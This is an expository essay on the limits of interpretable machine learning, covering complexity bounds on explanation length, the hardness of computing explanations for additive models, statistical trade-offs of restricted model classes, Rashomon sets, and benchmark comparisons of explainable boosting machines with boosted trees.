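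Rao also considers functions of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds $L$. Storing one value for each cell of a grid explains such a function to within $\delta$ everywhere, but the number of bits needed grows exponentially with $d$. Rao presents a lower bound as confirmation that this growth is unavoidable, but the bound is only about $d\log_2(L/\delta)$ bits, or 33 bits for $L=1$, $d=10$ and $\delta=0.1$. It also can't hold for every such function, since $f(x)=x_1$ has the same short formula for any $d$. Cheng and colleagues' result on storage shows that the hardest functions do require a number of bits exponential in $d$.

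No algorithm can compute $K(f)$ for every function, so an auditor can't use these theorems to find out whether a particular network has a short exact description. Even if it has one, that description may be useless to a reader. Suppose a network learned a board game only by playing against itself. The rules of the game, the training program and the seed of the random number generator describe the network exactly, because they determine every weight. They could be far shorter than the list of weights, but a reader would not learn from them why the network ranks one move above another.

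Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This conclusion is plausible if "unrestricted" includes systems that no short description approximates well, but a particular system may still have a short and accurate explanation.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the comparison. They study systems that choose their outputs at random, as chatbots and image generators do, and prove that four conditions can't all hold:

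- The system operates in a complex environment, where the right output is hard to describe even if the input is known.
- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation of the system.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the system gives output $y$ to input $x$. Suzuki and Wang measure performance by the expected log perplexity, the average of $-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)$, which is low if the system gives high probability to the outputs that actually occur. They measure the complexity of the environment by the average of $C(Y\mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the output when given the input. An explanation for input $x$ is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any precision. In place of interpretability, they use the explanation's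 length in bits, $\ell_x$, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They then prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)]+\mathbb{E}[\ell_X+2\log_2(\ell_X+1)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)]+c,$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every system.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible outputs, giving each a segment as long as its probability. For an output with probability 1/1,024, about 10 binary digits, and never more than 14, are enough to identify its segment. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the segments and recover the output from these digits. The explanation, the digits and a fixed decoding program therefore form a program for the output, so their combined length is at least $C(y\mid x)$. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation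 ends.

For example, suppose the outputs take 10,000 bits to describe and the system's log perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a faithful explanation must then be nearly 8,000 bits long, or about 1,140 characters of plain text.

Randomness in the environment doesn't by itself make explanations long. If the right output is 1,000 new coin flips each time, describing an output takes about 1,000 bits, but even the best system has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits. These two quantities cancel, and "fair coins" is a complete explanation. If the right output is the same patternless 1,000-bit string every time, a good system has a log perplexity near zero, and its explanation must contain about 1,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang use an example like the second to show that their bound can be far larger than the randomness of the outputs would imply.

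### How much the inequality covers

The inequality's lower bound on explanation length is never much more than the length of the output, because a program can always contain a copy of the output. The bound is at most about a page for a one-page answer, and negligible for a single yes–no prediction, such as whether someone will be arrested again. An explanation of the system's behaviour on all inputs must be at least as long as the one for any single input, up to a constant, but this barely raises the bound if every output is short. To get a substantial bound for a classifier, we would have to treat a long list of cases as one input and the list of their outcomes as one output.

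Whether the first condition holds is an empirical question, since $C$ is not computable. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program can generate text well, because text generation did not work well until large language models arrived. They also show that the complexity of the environment's exact probabilities would be the wrong measure, because tiny changes to the probabilities of two outputs can make the exact probabilities arbitrarily hard to describe, while a simple system that ignores the changes predicts almost as well as possible.

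Excessive length makes an explanation uninterpretable, but a short explanation isn't necessarily interpretable. The code and weights of an openly released model are a completely faithful explanation, but they are too long to read. Seven billion weights of 4 bits each make 28 billion bits. By Suzuki and Wang's estimate, a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take seven years. The training program of the network that taught itself a board game is short but still unreadable, so the theorem can rule out a readable explanation but can't guarantee one.

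Suzuki and Wang argue that a long but regular explanation, such as "01" repeated a million times, also has a short version, because a short program can print it. This is their reply to the objection that a long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular.

Complete faithfulness is a strict requirement, and Suzuki and Wang leave weaker versions to future work. Their inequality still constrains approximate explanations, because an explanation that gives slightly wrong probabilities is a completely faithful explanation of a slightly different system. If the explanation predicts outputs nearly as well as the original system does, its minimum length is nearly the same. In a complex environment, it can be short only if it predicts much worse or omits part of the behaviour.

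Suzuki and Wang accept this and recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They also recommend that institutions assume explanations will always be incomplete when they design AI governance. Where worse performance is acceptable, a simpler surrogate model can have a short, completely faithful explanation. This is compatible with Rudin's advice to use readable models for high-stakes decisions about people. Her examples are mostly noisy records, where the best achievable predictions may depend on only a few simple patterns. If they do, the first of the four conditions fails.

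### The cost of computing an explanation

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a timetable without clashes. A problem is *coNP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would do the same for every problem where a single easy-to-check counterexample proves that the answer is no. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for either kind of problem.

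In 2020, Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux used such categories to compare classes of models. They defined one class as more interpretable than another with respect to a question if answering it for the first class falls into a strictly easier category. One such question is which inputs form the smallest *sufficient* set. A set is sufficient if fixing its inputs at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A fast algorithm finds the smallest such set for linear models, but for neural networks the problem belongs to a category that researchers believe is harder than both NP and coNP.

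Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, extended this comparison to additive models. Their method for sufficient sets is simple enough to carry out by hand. Suppose an invented re-arrest model adds four contributions to a constant of −3 and predicts arrest if the total is at least 0. For one person, the contributions are:

| Input | Contribution | Lowest possible | Possible drop |
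|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prior offences | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Age | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Missed court dates | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Employment | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The total is 2.9, so the model predicts arrest. If every input can change, the total can fall by 7.2, to −4.3. We fix the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that can lower the total the most. With prior offences fixed, the total can still fall to −1.3. With age fixed as well, it can't fall below 1.2. This person's prior offences and age together therefore guarantee the prediction, though no single input does.

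The method works because the drops add up, so the best two inputs to choose are always those with the largest drops. In a general neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on the others, and no such ranking exists. The table also gives the smallest change that reverses the prediction. Changing prior offences alone can lower the total to −0.1.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that most methods for neural networks have a weaker goal, which is to find a sufficient set from which nothing can be removed. They start with all the inputs and release them one by one as long as the prediction remains certain. The result can depend on the order of release. If we release age first, the total can fall to 0.4, and releasing any other input would then allow it to drop below 0. This leaves a set of three inputs, although two are enough.

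### When an additive form is enough

The only difficult step in the method for additive models is finding the lowest or highest point of each curve. If an input takes only a few values, we can try them all, whatever kind of model produced the curve. If the curve is a spline made of cubic pieces, its lowest and highest points are at the ends of the pieces or where the slope is zero, so they are also easy to compute.

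Even a curve of one input can be difficult to search when a neural network computes it. Bassan and colleagues prove this by encoding $n$ yes–no variables as the binary digits of a single number. The network's first layers extract the digits, and the remaining layers evaluate a logical formula on them. The curve rises above a threshold only if some combination of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a neural additive model with continuous inputs is therefore coNP-hard.

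Their results for other questions show that difficulty depends as much on the question and the inputs as on the model:

| Question | Few values per input, any curves | Continuous inputs, splines | Continuous inputs, neural curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
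| Is this input irrelevant to every prediction? | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions keep the prediction? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of a numerical score | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of a yes–no prediction | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its category, and #P is the category of counting problems that correspond to NP. An input's *Shapley value* is the change in the expected output when we learn that input's value, averaged over every order in which we could learn the inputs. For the score of an additive model with independent inputs, it equals the height of that input's curve at its value minus the curve's average. This formula doesn't carry over to a yes–no prediction, which depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

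The third question is easier with continuous inputs than with inputs that take only a few values. If the curves are continuous and the model doesn't always give the same prediction, the other inputs can bring the total as close to the threshold as we like, so an input is irrelevant only if its curve is flat. With few values per input, the possible totals have gaps, and an input with a small effect may never change the prediction. Checking this may require going through every combination of the other inputs' values.

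Bassan and colleagues report that sufficient sets are also coNP-hard for additive models made of boosted trees, but their proof wrongly treats "is $x$ at least $2^j$?" as a test of whether the corresponding binary digit of $x$ is 1. But 4, which is 100 in binary, is at least 2 although its middle digit is 0. Trees that compare the same input with thresholds add up to a step function, with at most one more step than there are thresholds. An algorithm can list the height of every step, so smallest sufficient sets can be found in polynomial time. The explainable boosting machine already stores each finished curve as such a list.

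### Worst cases and ordinary plots

Hardness results describe the worst models in a class. The difficult neural curves in the proof have a separate stretch for each combination of $n$ yes–no variables. With 60 variables, a curve has more than $10^{18}$ stretches and its plot would look like a solid band, so the model would be unreadable even though it is additive.

If a curve varies gently, an ordinary plot nearly solves the problem. Suppose the age curve never rises or falls by more than 0.2 per year and we plot it at intervals of a tenth of a year. Its true minimum is at most 0.01 below the lowest plotted point. In the re-arrest example, the total stays at least 1.2 above the threshold once prior offences and age are fixed, so an error of 0.01 does not change the conclusion. Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing each input into a few bins, which many additive models already do. If the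 model itself uses the bins, the explanation is exact.

When neural curves need exact guarantees, a program called a verifier can check whether any allowed input changes a network's prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method that uses these checks to find a smallest sufficient set. The number of checks it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, while existing methods for general networks need exponentially many. Each check can still be slow in the worst case.

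The counting questions remain hard even for additive models with yes-no inputs, but Bassan and colleagues show that rounding can make them manageable. If 30 inputs each contribute between 0 and 10 whole points, only 301 totals are possible. An algorithm can count the ways to reach each total by adding one input at a time, without listing all of the more than one billion combinations. An estimate is often enough, and checking 10,000 random completions usually gives one within one percentage point of the true share that keep the prediction.

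Pair terms make the problem hard again even if every input is a yes–no answer. Suppose we want to divide a network of people into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups, which is an NP-hard problem. We can write it as a model with one yes–no input per person, which records the person's group, and one pair term per friendship, which adds a point if the two people are in different groups. The model predicts yes if the total reaches some target. Deciding whether any combination of answers produces a yes then solves the original problem. A heat map of any single term would have just four cells and be easy to read, but no fast method is known for working out what all the terms can do together. If the pairs form no closed loops, the problem becomes easy again, because an algorithm can work inwards from the ends of the chains.

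## What statistical theory says about the cost of restriction

With limited data, a learning method may choose a poor model even from a class that contains an excellent one. This risk usually grows with the size of the class. Restricting the class removes some good models but makes the choice among the rest more reliable. The amount of data mostly determines which effect is larger.

### Two parts of a model's error

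Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, study what happens when a learning method must choose from the interpretable subset $\mathcal H_I$ of a model class $\mathcal H$. They don't define interpretability and assume only that someone has sorted the models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, so their conclusions apply to short trees, additive models and any other restriction. The sorting can depend on the task and the audience but not on the training examples, because the usual guarantees fail if an analyst picks the subset after seeing how the models fit.

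The learning rule they analyse picks the model $\hat h$ with the lowest error on the training examples. If $R(h)$ is the error of $h$ on new cases and $R^*(\mathcal H)$ is the lowest such error in the class, then

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^*(\mathcal H)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^*(\mathcal H)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error of $\mathcal H_I$ is never lower than that of $\mathcal H$, because every model in $\mathcal H_I$ is also in $\mathcal H$.

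The estimation error tends to move the other way. Suppose that every model in the class has a training error within 3 percentage points of its error on new cases. The chosen model then does at most 3 points worse on new cases than in training. In training, it did at least as well as the model that does best on new cases, and that model's training error is at most 3 points above its error on new cases. The estimation error is therefore at most 6 points.

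A larger class has more chances to contain a model that fits the examples by luck, so its gaps can be wider. For a finite class and $n$ independent examples, a standard bound holds with 95% probability: no gap exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40\,|\mathcal H|)}{2n}}.$$

With ten yes-no inputs, there are 12,960 full decision trees of depth two (10 choices for the first question, 9 for each of the next two, and 16 ways to label the leaves). With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is 2.6 percentage points for these trees and 18.9 points for the class of all $2^{1024}$ yes-no functions of the same inputs. For an infinite class, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the class size in the bound. These are worst-case bounds, and actual gaps are often much smaller.

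### When restriction helps and when it hurts

Suppose a dataset has ten yes–no inputs, all 1,024 combinations are equally common, and the output includes noise with variance 1. A full table stores the average output for each combination and can represent any function of the inputs. An additive model has only 11 coefficients. When least squares fits $k$ coefficients to $n$ such cases, the squared estimation error is exactly $k/n$.

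Suppose also that interactions contribute a variance of 0.1 to the target. The approximation error is then 1 for the table, which is the unavoidable noise, and 1.1 for the additive model. Adding the estimation errors gives:

| Cases | Error of the full table | Error of the additive model | Effect of the restriction |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2,048 | 1.500 | 1.105 | Helps |
| 10,240 | 1.100 | 1.101 | Neutral |
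| 102,400 | 1.010 | 1.100 | Hurts |

The two models are equally accurate at 10,130 cases. In general, they are equally accurate at $1013\,\sigma^2/a$ cases, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $a$ is the variance of the interactions. The additive model therefore stays more accurate up to a larger number of cases when outcomes are noisier or interactions are weaker. If there are no interactions, the additive model is always more accurate, but with 102,400 cases its advantage is only 0.01, so the restriction again makes little difference.

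A restriction can also raise both parts of the error. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the estimation error of a class with capacity $C$ usually falls like $\sqrt{C/n}$, but may fall like $C/n$ if the class contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose a large class has a capacity of 100 and contains such a model, while its readable subset has a capacity of 10 and doesn't. With 10,000 cases, the estimation error is about 0.01 for the large class and 0.03 for the subset, ignoring constants. This may happen in tasks with little noise, such as image recognition.

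### How fast smooth functions can be learned

The table in the example has a fixed size. Learning a smooth function of continuous inputs also requires choosing how finely to divide the input space, and with many inputs there are soon too few cases for each region.

Suppose the target has $p$ bounded derivatives and $d$ inputs. To estimate its value at a point, we can fit a simple function to the cases in a surrounding box of side $h$. The simple function differs from the target by about $h^p$, which contributes $h^{2p}$ to the squared error. The box contains about $nh^d$ cases, so the noise contributes about $1/(nh^d)$. A smaller box reduces the first contribution and increases the second. They are equal when $h=n^{-1/(2p+d)}$, which gives a squared error of about

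$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}.$$

Stone proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980) and *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) that no method can improve this exponent for all such targets. With $p=2$, $d=10$ and 10,000 cases, the best box spans about half the range of every input but contains only about 14 cases. The squared error is about 0.07, ignoring constants.

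An additive model estimates only curves of one input each. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, showed that spline estimates of these curves converge at the rate $n^{-2p/(2p+1)}$, regardless of the number of inputs. In the example, each estimate uses a strip covering a sixth of one input's range and containing nearly 1,600 cases, and the squared error is about 0.0006. Adding up the errors of ten curves changes only the constant. Without the additive restriction, reaching the same error would take about 160 billion cases.

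For general smooth functions with $p=2$, the same formula gives:

| Inputs | Squared error with 10,000 cases | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 0.002 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 0.017 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 0.07 | 11 times |
| 20 | 0.22 | 64 times |

The top row still applies to the additive model, but its figure is the error relative to the best additive fit. Any interaction in the target adds an error that more data cannot remove. For the product of two inputs between 0 and 1, this added error is 1/144, or about 0.007, more than ten times the additive model's estimation error at 10,000 cases. If a target with ten inputs has interactions of this size, the additive model is still much more accurate than the general method at 10,000 cases. The general method would need about 36 million cases to match it, again ignoring constants.

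People who read a shape function often care about its slope, for instance whether risk rises with age, but the slope is harder to learn than the curve's height. Stone's 1980 exponent for the $m$-th derivative has $p-m$ in place of $p$ in the numerator. For the slope of one curve with $p=2$, the squared error falls only as $n^{-2/5}$, which is 0.025 at 10,000 cases, forty times the figure for its height. A curve can therefore predict well even though its small rises and dips are unreliable.

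### When many models are about equally good

The theory so far compares the best models of two classes but does not show whether a particular dataset has an accurate simple model. One proposed clue is how many accurate models of any kind the dataset has. Breiman used the term *Rashomon effect* for the existence of many different models with about the same error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

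Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the effect into a quantity. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the training error of a model $f$, and $\hat f$ the model in the class $\mathcal F$ with the lowest training error. The *Rashomon set* is

$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

If the lowest error is 20% and $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model with error up to 21%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class in this set.

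Semenova and colleagues give two versions of their argument that a large set should contain a simple model. The simpler version treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. If a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly optimal, a random sample of 526 is enough to give a 99% probability that its best model performs nearly as well as the best in the whole class. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, it takes a sample of 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random, but think that simple models may be spread through a complex class in a similar way.

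The other version uses an approximation theorem instead of a random sample. Suppose that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance $\delta$, and that a small change in a model changes its error only a little. If the set contains many separate balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least as many accurate simple models as balls.

This result depends mainly on the assumption about approximation, which already gives the single best model a simple neighbour with nearly the same error. A wider set only adds further examples. Without the assumption, even an enormous set may contain no simple model. For the target $x_1x_2$ with independent inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$, consider all functions whose mean squared distance from the target is at most 0.05. These functions form a ball around the target with infinitely many members, but none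 of them is additive, because the best additive model has a mean squared distance of 1/9.

Semenova and colleagues say that both assumptions are necessary and that most conditions of this kind are hard to verify in practice, so they looked for indirect evidence in 38 classification datasets. They trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on each dataset. They estimated the Rashomon ratio separately, by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with $\theta=0.05$.

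Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods had training errors within about 5 percentage points of one another, and their errors on new data were close to their training errors. The methods also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so similar performance doesn't prove that the ratio is large. Still, the finding suggests an easy first test, which is to run several standard methods and look for a readable model if they perform about equally well.

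Five points is a generous definition of "similar". Breiman's forests made half as many mistakes as single trees on the breast cancer data, but that gap of 3 points would count as no difference here. The ratios are also extremely small, at about $10^{-37}$% for a "large" one and $10^{-40}$% or less for a small one. At $10^{-37}$%, the random-sample argument would need a simple class with more than $10^{39}$ members. The ratios are small partly because the denominator includes a vast number of useless trees, so they may still rank datasets sensibly. But whether an accurate simple model exists then depends on how well simple models approximate the good complex ones.

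### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why large Rashomon ratios are common in data about people. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Random outcomes increase the variance of each model's measured error.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training error and error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they validate their models, and switch to a simpler class.
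4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly optimal.

Label noise makes models harder to tell apart. If we flip each label with probability $\rho$, a model's error changes from $e$ to $\rho+(1-2\rho)e$. With $\rho=0.2$, errors of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. The standard error of the better model's measured error on 1,000 cases also rises from 0.7 points to 1.3.

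For the third step, the researchers added label noise to four real datasets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The best depth fell as the noise increased. For the fourth, they measured ratios on 19 datasets. The ratios fell steadily as the trees became deeper or the linear models used more inputs. The total number of models grows very quickly. Ten yes–no inputs, for example, allow 12,960 full trees of depth two but about 850 million of depth three. The number of good trees also grows, but more slowly.

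They also tested whether noise enlarges the set of nearly optimal models even when the analyst doesn't change the class. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels and listed every nearly optimal sparse tree of depth four. As the noise increased, the number of such trees rose on average, and their predictions disagreed more on most of the datasets.

The fourth step compares each class with its own best model, so a high ratio among shallow trees doesn't show that any shallow tree matches the best complex model. The third step compares across classes, varying the depth of a single tree and, in a further experiment, the number of trees in a boosted model. A random forest handles noise differently, by averaging many deep trees, so choosing a shallower tree over a deeper one doesn't show that a single tree can match a forest. Semenova and colleagues note that the link between noise and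 larger sets rests mostly on experiments and that they tested it only for the share of misclassified cases.

In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin draws the stronger conclusion that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally can't occur together. She assumes enough noise and a simple class that can represent the functions in the complex class sufficiently well. The second condition is the approximation assumption again. On noisy data, the formula $1013\,\sigma^2/a$ supports her practical advice without referring to Rashomon sets, but it also shows that noise only delays the point at which a more flexible model predicts better, unless the interactions are negligible.

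### Which of the good models to read

Breiman pointed out that models that fit about equally well can imply that different inputs matter. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) argues that when the Rashomon ratio is large, the selected model reflects random variation in the data rather than a stable signal. Another sample from the same population might produce an equally short and accurate tree that splits on different inputs.

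How serious this is depends on how the models differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of nearly optimal models from how much they disagree about individual inputs. A linear model that includes age in both years and days has infinitely many sets of weights that give the same predictions, so the choice among them affects nobody. But if two models have equal error and disagree about a tenth of the people, the choice between them determines how the system treats those people.

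The size of the Rashomon set depends on the hypothesis class as well as the data. *Position* (2026), which argues that scientists should identify structure before they fit complex models, points out that Rashomon multiplicity exists within a chosen class and can shrink if the class changes.

Someone who wants a particular kind of model from the set has to search for it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing the whole set is generally intractable, and describes methods for finding a member with a desired property, such as less discrimination between groups. The search matters because a randomly chosen member may discriminate far more than the best available one. The same applies to readability, since most members of a large set may be unreadable.

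### Networks that fit noise and still predict well

Large neural networks seem to contradict the idea that learning works better with smaller hypothesis classes. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks learned nearly all of them. With the true labels, the same networks fit the training images almost perfectly and also classified new images well. Switching off the usual methods for limiting complexity lowered their accuracy on new images only slightly.

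*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this rules out the reply that training can reach only a small part of the class. If that were so, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Researchers call the phenomenon *benign interpolation*: the model fits every training example, including the noise, without harming its predictions. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues found a related pattern. As a class grows, test error falls, then rises until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

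Bounds on the gap between training error and true error can't explain this. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, every model is wrong on at least 10% of new cases. A network that fits the training data perfectly has a training error of 0, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points no matter how much data it is trained on.

The classical theorems remain true. Finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a *guarantee* that covers every possible distribution of the data, but a method without this guarantee may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. The objection therefore weakens the claim about small classes without reversing it. A small class protects against the worst case, but a larger class won't necessarily predict worse on a given dataset, and the estimation error of $k/n$ in the earlier example doesn't apply to models with more coefficients than cases.

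A common explanation is that among all the models that fit perfectly, training tends to find a simple one, such as the smoothest or the one with the smallest weights. Many researchers present this as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simplicity" here is a property of a single model, whereas in the classical theory it is a property of a class of models, and a theorem connects it to prediction. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model.

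Either kind of simplicity can occur without the other. The curves $\sin\alpha x$ have a single parameter, yet their class has infinite VC dimension, for much the same reason that a tiny network can store any function in the digits of one number. A class of ten enormous networks, fixed before anyone sees the data, is very small, although nobody can read any of the networks. With 10,000 examples, the bound for finite classes keeps all ten gaps below 1.7 percentage points. Limiting the length of a model's description does keep a class small, but the statistical benefit comes from the small number of models, not from their readability.

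In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) defends the classical preference for simplicity as a means of obtaining the theory's guarantees, without assuming that the truth is simple. Obtaining them requires restricting the class, or at least giving up some fit in exchange for simplicity. One guarantee is that training error will probably reveal whether the chosen class is inadequate. The training error of a perfectly fitted network gives no such warning. This advantage of restriction is modest in practice, however, because analysts can set data aside for testing. With 10,000 held-out cases, the bound for a class containing one model puts the measured error of any single model, readable or not, within 1.4 percentage points of its true error.

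The objection may also be weaker for the noisy tabular data on which Rudin bases her case. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who argue that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits images but is inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues also report that when Curth and colleagues recounted the effective number of parameters in several methods other than deep networks, the second fall in test error fit the classical U-shaped curve.

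Interpolating noisy labels isn't a readable alternative to restricting the model. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong at random, a decision tree that fits them all needs separate leaves for most of the wrong ones, and those leaves fit only noise.

### The cost of searching for a small formula

Estimation error is defined on the assumption that the learning method finds the model with the lowest training error. When it doesn't, Dziugaite and colleagues add an optimisation error, which measures how far the search falls short of that minimum. A class of readable models may have low approximation and estimation errors and still produce poor models because the search is too hard.

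They illustrate this with formulas made of three rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the formula predicts yes if all the conditions of at least one rule hold. One such formula might predict re-arrest for anyone who is under 21 and unemployed, or has more than three prior offences, or is under 30 and has missed a court date. With 20 yes–no inputs there are at most $3^{60}$ formulas, because each rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. This limit keeps the data requirement modest. If some formula fits perfectly, about 1,400 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that every formula that fits them all has an error below 5%.

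However, no algorithm can always find a three-rule formula that fits the examples in polynomial time unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The problem becomes easy if the learner may use a larger class. Just as "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", any three-rule formula can be rewritten as a list of clauses that must all be true, each containing one condition from every rule. With 20 inputs, there are at most $40^3=64{,}000$ possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes each clause that is false for some example with the answer yes. After one pass through the data, the remaining clauses form a formula that fits every example.

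Learning this quickly takes more data and produces a formula that is harder to read. By the same kind of bound, the larger class needs about 890,000 examples instead of 1,400. Three rules of five conditions each turn into 125 clauses, and the learner may keep many more, since it deletes a clause only when an example contradicts it. The short formula still exists, but recovering it from the long one would mean solving the original hard problem.

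Rudin nevertheless reports that current algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list every good tree. These algorithms search for trees with few leaves, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. They are not guaranteed to finish quickly on a new dataset.

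## Accuracy comparisons on tabular and scientific data

Theory does not determine how much accuracy researchers lose by using a readable model, so they have to measure it. DARPA, the US defense research agency, once illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph on which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin reprints the graph and calls it a "fictional depiction". In actual comparisons, the loss ranges from nothing to about 30 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

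### Twelve datasets at default settings

In *GAM(e) changer or not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five additive models with six standard ones, including random forests, boosted trees and a neural network. They used twelve tabular datasets with 205 to 103,904 rows and 8 to 99 inputs. They scored the seven yes-no tasks by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. They scored the five numerical tasks by root mean squared error (RMSE).

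In absolute terms, the best additive model trailed by at most 0.012 in F1 and 0.019 in RMSE, and the researchers concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data.

On this dataset, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) had an RMSE of 0.060, and XGBoost, a package for boosted trees, had an RMSE of 0.041. XGBoost's RMSE was about a third lower, and its mean squared error was less than half the EBM's.

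One of the two largest F1 gaps, 0.951 against 0.963 on airline data, also depends on what we count as readable. The model that scored 0.951 applies its curves to projections, and Zschech and colleagues found its graphs hard to interpret when many inputs contribute. Someone who wanted one curve per input would have had to accept a score of 0.951 or lower.

The researchers ran every model with its default or recommended settings. This treats all models alike, but the results depend on the defaults as well as the models. The neural additive model, for example, overfitted and produced jagged curves, which the researchers could not correct without extensive tuning.

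### Explainable boosting machines after tuning

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that its maintainers update as new models appear. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. A model "wins" against another on a dataset if its error is lower, and a model with rating $R_A$ should win against one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the rest of the rating system, in which a random forest at default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. The ratings use RMSE for numerical tasks, a measure of the predicted probabilities for tasks with several classes, and the AUC for yes-no tasks, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

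Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a company report of 31 October, reproduce the full leaderboard, with 99 entries and 51 datasets. "Tuned and ensembled" means that software tries many settings and combines the predictions of several resulting models. The last column gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset lowers the error of the model in that row:

| Model | Rating at default settings | Rating tuned and ensembled | Room for improvement |
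|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear model | 861 | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | – | 4.4% |

(Kumo-Tabular's last figure is for its default settings.)

At default settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform about equally well. Tuning and ensembling raise LightGBM by 227 points and the EBM by only 63, after which LightGBM should win 71% of the time. LightGBM probably gains more because its settings control how many inputs can interact, whereas an EBM normally allows interactions only between pairs of inputs, whatever its other settings.

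A win rate doesn't show how much the models' errors differ, but the last column allows a rough estimate. On a dataset where each model had its average room for improvement, LightGBM's error would be about 4% lower than the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's about 17% lower. If we measure error on a yes–no task as 1 minus the AUC, then when the EBM's AUC is 0.900, LightGBM's would be about 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular's about 0.917. The EBM also outranks random forests, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction.

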